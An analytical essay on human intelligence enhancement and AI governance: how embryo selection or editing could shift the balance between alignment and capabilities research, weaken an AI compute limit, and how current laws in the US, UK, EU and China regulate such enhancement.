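One of the arguments against enhancement that Benson-Tilsen collects in *HIA and X-risk part 2* is especially relevant to a limit on AI, because it concerns capabilities research, the work of making AI more capable. He calls this research "Red" when it is done in large, visible projects that greatly scale up methods that already work. "Blue" research is theoretical work on new ideas, which a few people can do by talking to each other and using ordinary computers. Most real work falls somewhere between the two.

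At any given time, a large project is more likely than theoretical research to set off a runaway improvement in AI. Over a longer period, theoretical research does more to bring AGI closer, because it supplies the ideas that later projects scale up. Governments can regulate large projects relatively easily, since a big data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat. Theoretical research is hard to detect, and legislators would struggle to define what to forbid.

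Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to speed up theoretical research more than large projects, because theorists are short of difficult ideas. But large projects have the money and prestige to recruit enhanced people, and their leaders might work faster for fear that enhanced rivals would overtake them. Governments might also work faster if a rival country was enhancing its people without sharing the method.

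Enhancement would speed up regulation less, because regulation depends less on brilliant ideas. Campaigners mostly need time and patient explanation to persuade voters and legislators that AI is dangerous, and negotiators need governments that are willing to listen. Most of the voters and legislators would also have been born too early to benefit from embryo selection or editing.

The consequences could be sudden. A tax office can cope with a few clever evaders, but if evasion improves faster than enforcement, at some point the office can no longer collect the tax. Benson-Tilsen suggests that AI researchers could escape regulation in a similar way.

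The MIRI team's agreement is vulnerable to this because better algorithms erode its thresholds. In the earlier example, where algorithms improved 3× a year, a research ban that halved the pace meant it would take 8.4 years, rather than 4.2, before a run at 10²² FLOP could match today's run at 10²⁴. If research depends mainly on people with IQs above 160, and its pace rises with the square root of their number, then four times as many of them would double the pace. A rise of 5 points in average IQ would therefore cancel the whole effect of the ban, bringing the time back to about 4.2 years.

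The ban could compensate by stopping a larger share of the researchers. To cut the pace by 90 per cent, governments would have to stop 99 in 100 able people from doing the work. With four times as many able people, governments would have to stop 399 in 400, and with 43 times as many, all but about one in 4,300. Finding such a small number of secret researchers would require much closer surveillance than counting chips does.

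Even if every child born from now on gained 5 points, enhanced people would take about 65 years to replace the whole workforce, so this pressure would build slowly. Meanwhile, the limit would also be becoming less effective for other reasons. In the earlier example of a limit that began in 2030, algorithms had already improved for thirty years when the first strongly enhanced children reached adulthood in 2060.

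Enhanced people could also strengthen the limit. They might help develop the tamper-resistant chips it still needs, and ways to check a data centre's work without exposing its secrets, though inspectors would still need governments to let them in. Enhanced researchers might also solve alignment, which would allow governments to lift the limit. This is the main reason Yudkowsky and Soares want to enhance people.

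### How the talent divides

If enhancement multiplied the number of alignment and capabilities researchers equally, it would speed up both kinds of work without changing which finished first. As an invented example, suppose 100 people work on alignment and need 2,000 person-years to solve it, while 900 work on capabilities and need 9,000 person-years to build a superintelligence. Alignment would take 20 years and the superintelligence 10. Enhancement then adds 3,000 equally able researchers. The table shows how the result depends on what they work on.

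| Share of the new researchers who work on alignment | Years to solve alignment | Years to build a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No new researchers | 20 | 10 |
| 10% (the same as before) | 5 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 2 | 3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 3.8 |

Alignment is solved first only if more than about 21 per cent of the new researchers work on it, roughly twice the original share. If only 10 per cent do, enhancement makes the situation worse, because governments have two and a half years instead of ten to agree on a limit.

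The required share could be much higher if alignment research benefits less from extra people, and Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons why it may. Capabilities researchers can run many experiments at once and easily combine their results. Many alignment problems might appear only in an AGI that nobody has built yet, and each researcher first has to understand why earlier approaches failed. Alignment research also depends more on patience and on finding faults in one's own ideas, which a higher IQ may not improve. If the speed of alignment research grows with the square root of the number of researchers, while that of capabilities research grows in direct proportion to the number, about 63 per cent of the new researchers in the example would have to choose alignment.

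This is partly offset because raising average intelligence increases the number of extremely able people by a larger factor than the number of moderately able people. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment benefits mainly from extremely able people, while capabilities research can also use people who are only somewhat above average. If alignment needs people with IQs above 160 and capabilities research can use anyone above 145, a 15-point rise in the average would multiply the first group by 43 and the second by 17. But theoretical work on AGI probably needs the rarest people too, and some of them would choose to do it.

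What able people do now is the best available guide to what enhanced people would do. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay objected that almost none of the millions of people with IQs above 145 work on AI risk. The reader also inferred that enhancement would do little for humanity's poor strategic judgement and could easily create harder strategic problems. The number of people with IQs that high is very uncertain. It is about 11 million if the world average is 100, an average taken from the richest countries, but only about one million if the world average is 90.

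The objection is weak evidence about judgement but a stronger argument about how talent divides between safety and capabilities work. Even if people with IQs above 145 were a thousand times as likely as others to work on AI safety, enhancement could still increase the danger if they were also far more likely to work on capabilities. Benson-Tilsen himself says there is far more theoretical research on capabilities than research on alignment, and that people keep joining large AI projects despite many public warnings. If enhanced people made the same choices, strong enhancement would probably increase the risk from AI.

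Benson-Tilsen answers that a society which directs its most capable people towards dangerous work already has a serious problem, and may need more intelligence to fix it. That may be true in the long run, but the extra researchers would arrive before anyone had fixed the problem.

The division of talent matters in the same way for the deliberate harm that worries Persson and Savulescu. Suppose 250,000 people could cause a catastrophe, one in a million of them tries to each decade, and defenders stop 90 per cent of attempts. The expected number of successful attempts is then 0.025 per decade. With four times as many such people, defenders would have to stop 97.5 per cent of attempts to keep the risk the same. With 43 times as many, they would have to stop 99.8 per cent.

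Enhancement would also increase the number of able defenders. If each doubling of their number halved the share of attempts they missed, the extra defenders would cancel out the extra attackers. Enhancement would raise the risk if each doubling achieved less than that, and lower it if each achieved more. Nobody has measured this effect, and it probably varies between threats.

A capability limit on AI would change which fields enhanced people work in. If companies could not legally run large training projects, they would have fewer well-paid jobs to offer enhanced people, and more of those people might choose alignment or medicine. The limit would have much less effect on people who wanted to work on the theory of AGI, since they could continue privately on an ordinary computer.

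## Setting rules for human enhancement

Many governments already restrict some ways of making people more intelligent. They do so to protect children from unsafe procedures and to prevent a return of eugenics, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. Their rules therefore depend on the method, not on how much it could raise intelligence. In the United States, for example, parents may choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, but doctors may not start a pregnancy with an embryo edited to prevent cancer.

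### The law in late 2026

| | Choosing embryos by predicted IQ | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Brain implants |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal ban | Illegal, because regulators may not consider a trial | Regulated as medical devices |
| United Kingdom | Illegal for clinics | Illegal, with up to ten years in prison | Regulated as medical devices |
| European Union | Depends on the country; many allow tests only for serious disease | EU law bans trials | Regulated as medical devices; the rules also cover some non-medical brain stimulation |
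| China | Clinics may test only for medical reasons | Illegal, with up to seven years in prison | Regulated as medical devices; ethics guidelines put restoring lost function first |

The U.S. Congress bans gene-edited babies through a clause in a budget law, Section 734 of *H. R. 5371*. The clause forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to acknowledge any application for a trial that uses embryos with a heritable genetic change. The FDA must treat such an application as never received, so the trial cannot lawfully begin. Privately funded laboratories may still edit embryos that nobody will implant.

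Congress first passed this clause in December 2015 and has renewed it in every budget since. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reported that in June the House of Representatives passed a bill for fiscal 2027 with the same clause. According to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), no 2027 budget bill had passed the Senate by late November, and a stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December. Stopgap laws normally keep the previous year's conditions. If the clause lapsed, the FDA could consider an application but would not have to approve it.

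The clause is also evidence that a limit can last even when it has to be renewed regularly, since this one has survived for more than a decade. But legislators face little opposition when they renew it, because no company could yet sell what it forbids. Some of the world's richest companies would oppose renewing a limit on AI.

British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions on a regulator's list. Patients can partly get round this by asking for their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to a company abroad that can score it for IQ. The EU lets its member states set their own rules on embryo testing. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits "eugenic practices, in particular those aiming at the selection of persons", but the official explanation gives organised programmes such as forced sterilisation as examples, so the Charter probably does not cover parents who choose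 for themselves.

### The edited babies and the call for a moratorium

He Jiankui, who edited the embryos of the twin girls born in 2018, broke Chinese ethical rules, but China had no specific law against what he did. In 2019 a court in Shenzhen instead convicted him of practising medicine illegally, after finding that his team had forged ethical approval, and sentenced him to three years in prison. By then a third edited child had been born. In 2021, China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

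The authorities acted after journalists and He Jiankui had made the births public. A scientist who didn't want fame might have escaped notice, so the lack of other known cases is only weak evidence that nobody else has tried.

On 27 May 2025, three organisations representing gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable genome editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). One of them, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, argued that there is too little evidence of safety, that few patients need the technique when other therapies are advancing, and that there is no global agreement on the ethics (ISCT, 2025). The call has no legal force and is meant to guide national legislatures (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the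 human germline*).

The three organisations repeated the call that November because of commercial efforts to make heritable editing seem normal. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) rejects the claim that the technology is ready. In August 2026, Smith and Hunt's *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* restated the case and added eugenics and greater inequity to the unresolved problems.

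None of these three reasons is a concern that enhanced people might endanger civilisation. Two of them would weaken if editing became safe and clearly useful, leaving only the ethical dispute. Aguirre cites humanity's restraint in bioengineering people as a precedent for limiting AI, but that restraint has lasted mainly because the technique is risky and offers parents little. No safe method that parents badly want has yet tested it.

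### The companies

At least two American companies are working on embryo editing. Origin Genomics, in New York, tests its editing tools on stem cells from embryos donated by couples with inherited diseases. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, told NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) that she hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban. Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026).

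Both companies say they want to prevent disease. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, told NPR that he doesn't believe private companies in the field are honest about their motives, and that their real business is improving babies. Tie denies that this is true of Origin. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a June 2025 meeting in Berkeley where about 100 people discussed editing embryos to make people smarter and stronger as well as healthier. Benson-Tilsen co-founded the non-profit that organised the meeting, so he is a campaigner for enhancement as well as a theorist.

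Motives matter less than they seem to, because treating disease and raising intelligence would use the same tools. A company that proved it could safely make one change for a disease would have done part of the work needed to make a hundred changes for intelligence. A law could permit the first use and forbid the second by listing approved changes, much as British law lists the conditions for which clinics may test.

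### UNESCO's recommendation

In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology, which covers devices that measure or influence the nervous system. Under the recommendation, as summarised in a guide by three national commissions for UNESCO, healthy children should not use neurotechnology to optimise their performance. Employers may introduce it only if each worker freely opts in and can opt out at any time, and nobody may pressure people to use it. Governments should make sure that enhancement does not worsen inequality.

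The recommendation does not call for a ban on enhancement for consenting adults, and Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes that it is not legally binding. It covers devices and data, not genes. A school that gave healthy pupils headbands to raise their test scores would therefore go against it, but parents who selected an embryo for the same purpose would not, even though embryo selection, unlike wearing a headband, cannot be reversed.

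### What differs from governing AI

Governments can control AI through its few suppliers, but fertility medicine has thousands of clinics around the world, and most of their equipment has ordinary uses. Once somebody has an embryo's DNA data, they can calculate a polygenic score on a laptop. Patients can also travel. Alta Charo, a professor emerita of law and bioethics, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics open wherever the rules are loosest. When the family comes home, the child looks like any other, and if the embryo was selected rather than edited, the child's DNA carries no trace of it.

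The law also protects parents' choices, whereas companies have no comparable right to train AI models. In 2012, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Italy for refusing to let Rosetta Costa and Walter Pavan, who both carried the gene for cystic fibrosis, screen their embryos. Italy would have allowed an abortion if the foetus was affected. The court found that the refusal violated the couple's right to private and family life. The ruling concerned a serious disease and doesn't give anyone a right to select for IQ, but it shows that a government needs a coherent reason to interfere with parents' choices.

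History supports this protection. American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, often because officials had labelled them feeble-minded. Governments can do great harm by deciding which people may be born, even if enhancement itself is harmless.

Scattered clinics, travel and parents' rights make enhancement harder to control than AI. The main thing that makes it easier is that the controls don't have to work nearly as well. Suppose 10,000 couples a year wanted an illegal procedure and the authorities stopped 99 per cent of them. The other 100 a year would produce 2,000 enhanced adults in a generation, among billions of people. But if inspectors stopped 99 out of 100 projects to build a superintelligence, the remaining one might kill everyone.

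Humans develop slowly, which gives regulators time to notice problems. But it also means that regulators approve enhancements for later children before they know how the first ones turned out, and nobody can recall those children.

### How large the steps should be

Britain has introduced one heritable technique in small steps. In 2015, Parliament allowed clinics to replace faulty mitochondria with a donor's. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own. The regulator approves each patient separately, and the clinic that pioneered the treatment had reported eight births by July 2025, so any problem would have harmed very few families.

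Regulators need to study more children to detect rarer problems. If none of the first 300 children has a particular disorder, regulators can be about 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than one in 100. To be equally confident that it affects fewer than one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 children without the disorder. Some problems also appear late. Schizophrenia, for example, usually begins in the late teens or twenties.

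The argument for larger steps is that small ones take too long. If regulators allowed 5 points at a time and let each group grow up before the next step, adults with a 50-point gain would appear after 200 years. With 15-point steps, it would take 80 years. If regulators checked each group at the age of five instead, 5-point steps would take 65 years, but regulators could learn little about a child's adult character from her health at that age. Yudkowsky and Soares want intelligence to rise slowly and also want researchers more able than Einstein. An AI treaty is unlikely to last long enough to achieve both with methods that act on embryos.

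A limit on step size is easier to design for embryo selection than for AI, because a regulator can cap the number of embryos that parents choose from. Better science would weaken this cap, as better algorithms weaken a cap on training compute, but the effect on embryo selection has a known maximum. With a cap of ten embryos, the gain could rise from about 5 IQ points to about 11.5 at most. The law would also have to forbid repeated selection and limit the number of genetic edits. Italy had a similar cap, allowing doctors to create no more than three embryos at a time, until its Constitutional Court struck down the limit in 2009.

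### Who should have access

Restricting enhancement to selected families would keep the numbers small while regulators learned about its effects, and might let a government favour people it trusted. *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues instead that society has a strong interest in equal access once the expensive early stage is over, since companies already sell embryo screening, and that keeping enhancement from most people would cause justified conflict. Benson-Tilsen admits that open access is harder to defend as a way of reducing AI risk, because some enhanced people will do dangerous work. He assumes open access partly because it is the stricter test of his case.

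Open access is better in the long run, but making a method legal for everyone does not mean everyone can use it. IVF accounts for about 2.6 per cent of American births. If all of those children gained 5 IQ points, the average for their generation would rise by only 0.13 points. Even if public funding covered the cost of IVF, most other couples would have to give up conceiving naturally to use it, and the women would face hormone injections and surgery.

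How much unequal access matters depends on the size of the gain. Suppose only the richest tenth of families use a method, and their children would otherwise have had the same range of IQs as everyone else. With a gain of 5 points, those children would make up 24 per cent of people above 145. With 15 points they would make up 65 per cent, and with 30 points 93 per cent. A society could probably tolerate 24 per cent, since expensive schools already give rich children an advantage. At 93 per cent, a hereditary class could fill nearly all the jobs that require rare ability. A government should therefore make sure that poorer families can use a strong method before it lets richer ones use it widely.

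### Intelligence alone or with other traits

Parents choosing among embryos could select for health or temperament as well as intelligence, but each extra trait reduces the gain in the others. If they give equal weight to two unrelated traits that polygenic scores predict equally well, the gain in each falls by a factor of √2. With ten embryos, a gain of 5.2 IQ points falls to 3.7 with two such traits and 2.3 with five.

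Rejecting the embryos with the worst risks gives up less of the gain in IQ than trying to improve every trait at once. If a couple with ten embryos discards the three with the highest predicted risk of a serious mental illness and picks the one with the highest IQ score from the other seven, the expected gain is still about 4.5 points. This would guard against some side effects of selecting for intelligence, but it wouldn't help with kindness or judgement, because there are no good genetic scores for them.

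Even if there were a good score for kindness, a government would have reason not to require its use. Officials would have to define kindness, and a government that feared protest might define it as obedience. Leaving the choice to parents would produce more variety, which protects a society from a shared mistake. But parents might not choose kindness if they thought it would put their child at a disadvantage.

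### Compulsory moral enhancement

Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008 that a safe moral enhancement should be obligatory, like education or fluoride in drinking water, because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it. This follows from their fear that a few malicious people will gain the power to destroy civilisation. A voluntary treatment would not stop those people if they were all among the 1 per cent who refused it.

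A compulsory treatment could in principle reach them, but a government would have to find everyone who refused and decide what counts as moral. The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield has argued that if moral enhancement is compulsory, it should also be covert. Citizens could not correct a mistake in a covert programme, because they would not know that anyone had changed them. A flaw in the treatment would affect everybody at once, as a flaw in an AI model affects every copy. The rulers, who could do the most harm, would also be best placed to avoid the treatment.

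The proposal is also premature, because no drug reliably makes people more moral. In some experiments oxytocin, a hormone that researchers once hoped would increase trust, made people favour their own group over outsiders. Voluntary treatment raises fewer problems, and some is already available, such as therapy for violent offenders who ask for it.

Governments can better reduce the danger from malicious people by controlling access to dangerous jobs and materials. The United States already screens the people who handle its nuclear weapons and can remove someone who becomes unreliable. It could do the same for people who work with deadly viruses or frontier AI, whether or not they are enhanced. Screening would miss some dangerous people, but it would not alter anyone's motives.

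### Coercion and competition between states

UNESCO's rules about consent would protect an adult worker from an employer who wanted her to have an implant, but not from competition with colleagues who had one. If most of her colleagues had implants and finished their work in half the time, she could still refuse one, but she might lose her job. A government could forbid employers to ask about enhancement, but it could not forbid them to reward the results. It could reduce this pressure by keeping enhancement rare or by making it available to everyone, though both would be difficult.

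A child enhanced before birth cannot consent. That is true of every decision parents make before a birth, but some parents who pay for enhancement may expect something from the child in return. Governments can forbid contracts that commit a child to an employer or a career, and can ban armies and companies from sponsoring embryos. *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that a state willing to force enhancement on its people might also force those it enhances to work on AI.

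Competition between states is less urgent in human enhancement than in AI. A government that discovered a rival's enhancement programme after ten years would still have about ten years before the first children reached adulthood. Its own enhanced children would be a decade behind, but a few thousand gifted young scientists are unlikely to win a war in that time. An AI project might finish before other states could respond. An agreement on enhancement would therefore need much less intrusive inspection than the AI treaty.

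The bigger danger, which Benson-Tilsen raises, is that a country would hurry to build AGI if a rival kept an enhancement method to itself. Sharing the method would weaken this motive. An agreement to publish medical results would too, and it would also help doctors in every country find side effects sooner.

### Four regimes

| Regime | What it assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit both | People as they are can make AI safe, or live well without superintelligence | If they can't, the AI limit may never end safely |
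| Limit only AI | Ordinary institutions can govern enhanced people, and enough of them will work on safety | Enhanced theorists could undermine the AI limit |
| Limit only enhancement | Developers can control advanced AI | It leaves the faster and larger danger in place |
| Limit neither | Defences will improve as fast as threats | One failure could be irreversible |

American law comes closest to limiting human enhancement but not AI. Congress forbids trials with edited embryos, while the White House relies on a voluntary accord for superintelligence. No legislator seems to have argued that edited babies are the greater threat to humanity. This combination arose because doctors and scientists feared for the babies' health decades before most politicians had heard of superintelligence. Of the four combinations, it is the hardest to defend on grounds of catastrophic risk.

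An advantage of limiting neither AI nor human enhancement is that governments gain no new powers over researchers or parents. A supporter might also argue that a free society will find cures and defences faster than dangers, and that bans favour whoever breaks them. But superintelligent AI would probably arrive long before strongly enhanced people did. Humans would then face it with roughly today's abilities, so the rules on enhancement would make little difference to the outcome.

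Rules on enhancement matter most if governments do limit AI, because only then might enhanced people grow up before advanced AI is built. Supporters of limiting both can argue that a society already struggling to contain one dangerous change should not start another, and that enhanced theorists would make the AI limit harder to keep. But some countries would allow enhancement despite a ban. *HIA and X-risk part 2* notes that countries which ignored international pressure against enhancement would tend to resist AI rules too. Enhanced people would then live in the countries most likely to break the AI limit.

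Yudkowsky and Soares favour limiting only AI. They don't think enhancement could run alongside an AI race, because even very able researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that people who disagree about enhancement can still cooperate to stop AI, and can argue later about whether to ban or subsidise enhancement. This is sensible politics, since a treaty would lose support if it also required governments to endorse enhancement. But if the argument takes ten years, the first strongly enhanced researchers will start work ten years later, and the treaty may not last that long.

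Whether to limit human enhancement as well as AI depends on how much enhancement would help with alignment. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI limit lasts 40 years, and that failing to solve alignment by then means a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. If enhancement raises the chance of solving alignment from 30 per cent to 50, the risk of catastrophe falls from 35 per cent to 25. Enhancement is then worth allowing if the chance that it causes a catastrophe in some other way is below about 13 per cent. If it raises the chance of solving alignment only from 30 per cent to 32, the threshold falls to about 1.5 per cent. Today's methods are too weak to help much with alignment or to add much risk, so the case for allowing them rests on ordinary benefits to families.

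### Whether different rules are consistent

A government can apply one principle to both AI and human enhancement, which is to restrict the creation of any mind that could do irreversible harm before others could notice and stop it. This would restrict a superintelligence that copies itself and thinks hundreds of times faster than people. It would still allow enhancement that gives a child 5 or 15 more IQ points, because she would grow up slowly, could not copy herself and would be no more able than many people already alive. A critic can call it prejudice in favour of humans to ban machines more intelligent than people while permitting people more intelligent than everyone else. That would be true if the ban were based on intelligence alone, but this principle bases it on the risk of irreversible harm.

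The same principle would not exempt everything human. An emulation of a kind person's brain, running on thousands of machines at 100 times normal speed, should fall under the rules for AI, although it might also have rights that an ordinary program lacks. A method that added 50 points to the IQs of gifted children would be a harder case. Governments could reasonably forbid that method at first while allowing smaller gains, just as they could forbid a general autonomous superintelligence while allowing a program that predicts how proteins fold.

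People also have a claim to freedom that most AI systems probably lack. Once an enhanced child is born, a government owes her the same freedom as anyone else, even if it later decides that enhancement was a mistake. It can't tax her intelligence, bar her from science or keep her under watch because of how her parents chose her. The strict rules therefore have to apply to clinics and companies before a child is born.
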